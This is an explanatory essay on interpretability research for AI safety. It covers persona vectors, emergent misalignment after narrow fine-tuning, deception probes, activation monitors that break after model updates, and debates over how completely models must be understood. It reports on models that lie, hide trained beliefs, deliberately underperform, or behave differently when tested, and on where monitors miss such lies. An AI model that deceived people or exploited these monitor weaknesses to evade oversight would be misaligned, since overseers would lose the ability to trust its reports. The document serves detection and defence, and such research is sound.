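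Persona vectors can remain effective through much of a model's training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Extraction first worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The results were similar for Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data.

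Yet the directions changed a lot. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Old vectors still work for steering, perhaps because they point partly in the right direction. A monitor that used one might do badly, but the experiment didn't test monitoring.

Whether a trait has a usable vector also depends on the model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if the model normally scored below 70 out of 100 for it and steering raised the score by at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, but only 18 were in gpt-oss-20b. The model already showed most of the rest strongly.

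Zeng and colleagues also added two vectors at a time to Qwen3-8B, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs interfered so badly that both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. This never happened when one of the traits was one of the model's defaults. A developer who wants to change two traits therefore has to test the combination, even if each vector works well by itself.

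### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in models trained on different harmful datasets, and used a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that narrow training might have such broad effects because safe behaviour in many domains depends on the same few directions, so training that reverses them in one domain weakens safety in the others.

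Soligo and colleagues' result concerned directions and left open whether the same heads were responsible. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they found a misaligned direction by averaging the difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved layer 23's activity towards that direction.

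Of the 368 heads ranked this way, three of the top five were the same in all three versions. Three random sets of five would almost never share even one head, although this comparison slightly overstates the result if heads just below layer 23 tend to score higher.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output while it wrote answers to nine new prompts:

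| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads also seem to work similarly. Haseeb and Tahir measured how much the three shared heads raised a model's preference for fixed misaligned answers. Copying activity from another version's heads restored 59% to 119% of this effect on average.

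So even a list of heads can carry over between models fine-tuned on different topics, as expected from their common origin. But the test used only nine prompts, one training run per topic and one original model. The fixed answers also came from the medical version, which may have favoured that version.

The results support a warning and suggest a partial treatment. They don't show that the treatment removes the mechanism, because the sports version still gave a misaligned answer about one time in nine after the replacement.

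### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes in 2025 by comparing a model's activity under honest and dishonest instructions. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which set the alarm threshold using single-token scores instead of each response's average score. After they corrected the discrepancy, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in the role-play test.

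Even a well-calibrated probe may fail on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. Researchers usually measure a probe's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it in three other settings. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model had to report on its trading, and 0.606 when the model deliberately underperformed.

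Probes trained on the new settings scored at least 0.869 in all three cases, so the information was present. Yoo and Skapars therefore looked for better directions within the role-play data. They took the 100 directions along which activity varied most in that data and asked a language model to describe each one from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples. A judge then rated how well each direction should generalise.

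A new probe that used only the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on trading reports and 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The directions that carried over best seemed to represent the contrast more abstractly, while the original probe relied on details of the role-play. This is some evidence for coarser descriptions, but it comes from one model, and Yoo and Skapars didn't ablate the directions to check that they represent what the descriptions suggest.

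An abstract label can also be wrong. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had four models play deceptive and honest roles, and used the difference in average activity between the two roles as a lie detector. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.916 across a benchmark's datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The detector also did better than such probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but it did worse on Qwen, at 0.453 against 0.559.

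One dataset consisted mainly of lies in which the model denied knowing an answer it did know. A direction built from roles that deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of these lies on Llama, but it also flagged 95% of honest denials. Al Zami and colleagues then compared only responses with the exact words "I do not know the answer." On these, Llama's three main role-play directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions. The apparent deception direction was largely a direction for denying knowledge. In Goodman's terms, "deception" and "denying knowledge" fitted the earlier examples equally well but gave different predictions for honest denials.

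A more specific direction did better. The researchers gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, followed every question with the same denial, and took the difference in the model's activity between the two sets. On identically worded responses, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the range of random directions. It scored just above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

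Detectors seem to have even more trouble going from prompted lies to lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. They compared the balanced accuracy of four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

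| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The fourth detector was another language model with access to the suspect's written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on trained lies, but partly because the researchers had discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

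The researchers retrained the other detectors for every model, so out-of-date detectors can't explain the drop. To find the cause, they prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The first two detectors still scored near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later failure.

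A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and fine-tuning may instead teach a model to repeat the statement without any hidden belief that it is false. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such hidden beliefs in seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive. But showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test lie detectors only on lies they already have some way to detect.

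Some evidence is encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that the signal carried over between languages. To compare models with different coordinates, it described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. It varied the template used to elicit lies, a smaller change than training a model to lie.

Deception may have both a general signal and several specific ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained for 16 types of deception. The probe trained for a given type was among the three best at detecting it for only 8 of the 16 types. Many probes detected types such as evasion and forgery well, perhaps because they had learned a common sign of deceptive intent. A developer can reasonably use such a probe as one warning among several, but a low score is not good evidence of honesty.

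### What an update does to a monitor

A probe that works on a model may fail after the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then changed the models in 12 ways without retraining the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54%.

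*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where training to refuse harmful requests lowered AUROC by about 0.08 to 0.10. But in Duan's experiments, the refusal probes were the most stable, with a large drop in 8% of cases across all updates, compared with 57% for the personal-information probes. We therefore can't assume that changing a behaviour will break the monitor for that behaviour but not the others.

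When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. The models still made the relevant distinctions, but the directions had moved. Another repair, which needed no new labels, used the two versions' activity on the same prompts to learn how to convert one into the other. It recovered at least half of the loss, the threshold for success, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

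A probe can also fail without any change in its AUROC. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless prompts cross the alarm threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then applied them to updated versions of the models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them.

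A developer can detect this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the scores. In one set of updates, their method caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Resetting the threshold using the same prompts restored the intended rate. To check how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, the developer also needs labelled harmful examples.

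### How completely must researchers understand a model?

Researchers disagree about how much detail to aim for, partly because they have different uses in mind. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in 2025, describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now tries to solve particular safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

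Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one example in support of the pivot. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse. This gave useful evidence about whether the model's good behaviour in tests could be trusted, and it didn't require finding a circuit.

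Success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. Joshi and colleagues don't reject the pragmatic approach, but they want its users to state which quantity they measured and under what conditions the result should hold elsewhere. For example, they note that even when a probe is highly accurate, steering along the same direction may not reliably change behaviour. The deception probes support their point, because a high score on prompted lies gave little indication of how well the probes would do on trained lies.

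*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers following the pragmatic approach judge every project by a metric, the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric rather than what produced understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. These are good reasons to fund some open-ended research, but they don't help a developer who has to decide this month whether a monitor is reliable.

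Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should study neural networks from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns of activity. They see networks as complex systems whose behaviour we can't piece together from their smallest parts, just as knowing how transistors work tells us little about a computer program. Studying parts separately also assumes that a part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole network. Self-repair after ablation is one case where this assumption fails.

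Persona vectors and deception probes both follow this top-down approach. They were quick to find, and some lasted through a great deal of training, but the direction for deception tracked the wording of denials rather than deception itself. They are also averages over many responses. If a model behaves differently in one conversation in a million, an average over a hundred responses is very unlikely to reveal it.

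The case for complete reverse engineering rests largely on such exceptions. If researchers could list everything a model represents and computes, they could check the list for mechanisms of deception. One participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimates how complete the list would have to be. If we replaced GPT-4's computation with an explanation that recovered less than about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a very crude predictor, the result would predict text only about as well as GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might therefore cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

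Existing explanations were far from the 99% standard. The participants guessed that replacing an induction head with a strict rule for induction would recover 10% to 20% of its contribution. One of the best explanations they knew of, for a GPT-2 small head that suppresses copying, recovered 77%, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%. But another participant doubted that 99% was necessary, because the important differences between two models may be concentrated in a few places. Some of the missing performance may also be due to disruption from ablation rather than an unknown algorithm.

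Doubts about feasibility have since grown. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". If Nanda is right, we are least likely to get the kind of explanation that would best support a claim of absence. A partial explanation can still be enough for the other three uses.

### One claim at three levels

The claim that a model defers to a user's stated answer can be about an algorithm, a direction in activation space or a list of attention heads. The table combines results from the tests of hints in multiple-choice questions and the study of persona vectors. A safety case would need all of these results for the model it covers.

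| Version of the claim | Conditions tested so far | What would show it had lapsed | What to recheck after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model identifies the answer the user favours and makes it more likely | Behaviour on multiple-choice and open questions, but no swaps of the variable "favoured answer" | The model stops switching to the user's answer, or swapping the variable has no effect wherever a thorough search places it | How often the model switches in each format, then the swaps, with a new mapping if the old one fails |
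| A sycophancy vector at one layer controls deference | General sycophancy in responses to 20 prompts, at layer 16 or 20 of OLMo-3 7B | Adding or subtracting the vector changes deference no more than a random vector of the same size | The vector's effect and, if it serves as a monitor, its false alarms and missed cases |
| Eight named heads cause most switches | Multiple-choice questions with hints, in several versions of one model | Patching these heads reverses no more switches than patching eight random ones | The same patching test on new questions, then a new ranking of all heads |

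The first version is the best basis for a warning, because it covers any way a user might reveal which answer they favour, but it is also the least tested as a claim about a mechanism. A proper test could use two prompts, one in which the user favours B and another in which the user favours C. If the researchers have found where the model represents the favoured answer, copying the activity there from the second prompt into the first should make the model more likely to answer C.

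The second version gives an engineer something to monitor, but the existing test doesn't quite match the claim. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model judge how sycophantic the responses were, rather than counting how often the tested model gave up a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one. Adding a vector also shows only that the vector can produce the trait. To show that the model relies on it, researchers would have to subtract the vector and find that the model gives up correct answers less often.

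The third version gives the most precise way to change the behaviour, but it must be limited to the narrowest set of cases. The heads accounted for most switches on multiple-choice questions but few on open ones. A developer should therefore include "on multiple-choice questions with hints" in the claim, and test separately whether patching the heads harms anything else.

An invented example shows how one version can fail while another still holds. Before an update, the model switches to the user's answer on 40% of multiple-choice questions, and patching the eight heads reverses 90% of these switches. After the update, it still switches on 38% of questions, but patching the same heads reverses only 12% of the switches, compared with 5% for random heads. The claim about those heads now largely fails, but the warning is as justified as before. A developer who measured only the old heads might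 think that the model had stopped deferring. If a new search finds eight other heads that reverse 85% of switches on questions not used in the search, the developer can make the third claim again with the new heads.

Suppose a later version of the model never switches in 3,000 tests. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of switching is below about 0.1% on similar questions in the same format. The tests don't show that the model no longer has a mechanism for deferring to users. The safety case can use the 0.1% figure directly, but it needs separate evidence for open questions, long conversations and users who reveal their opinions indirectly.
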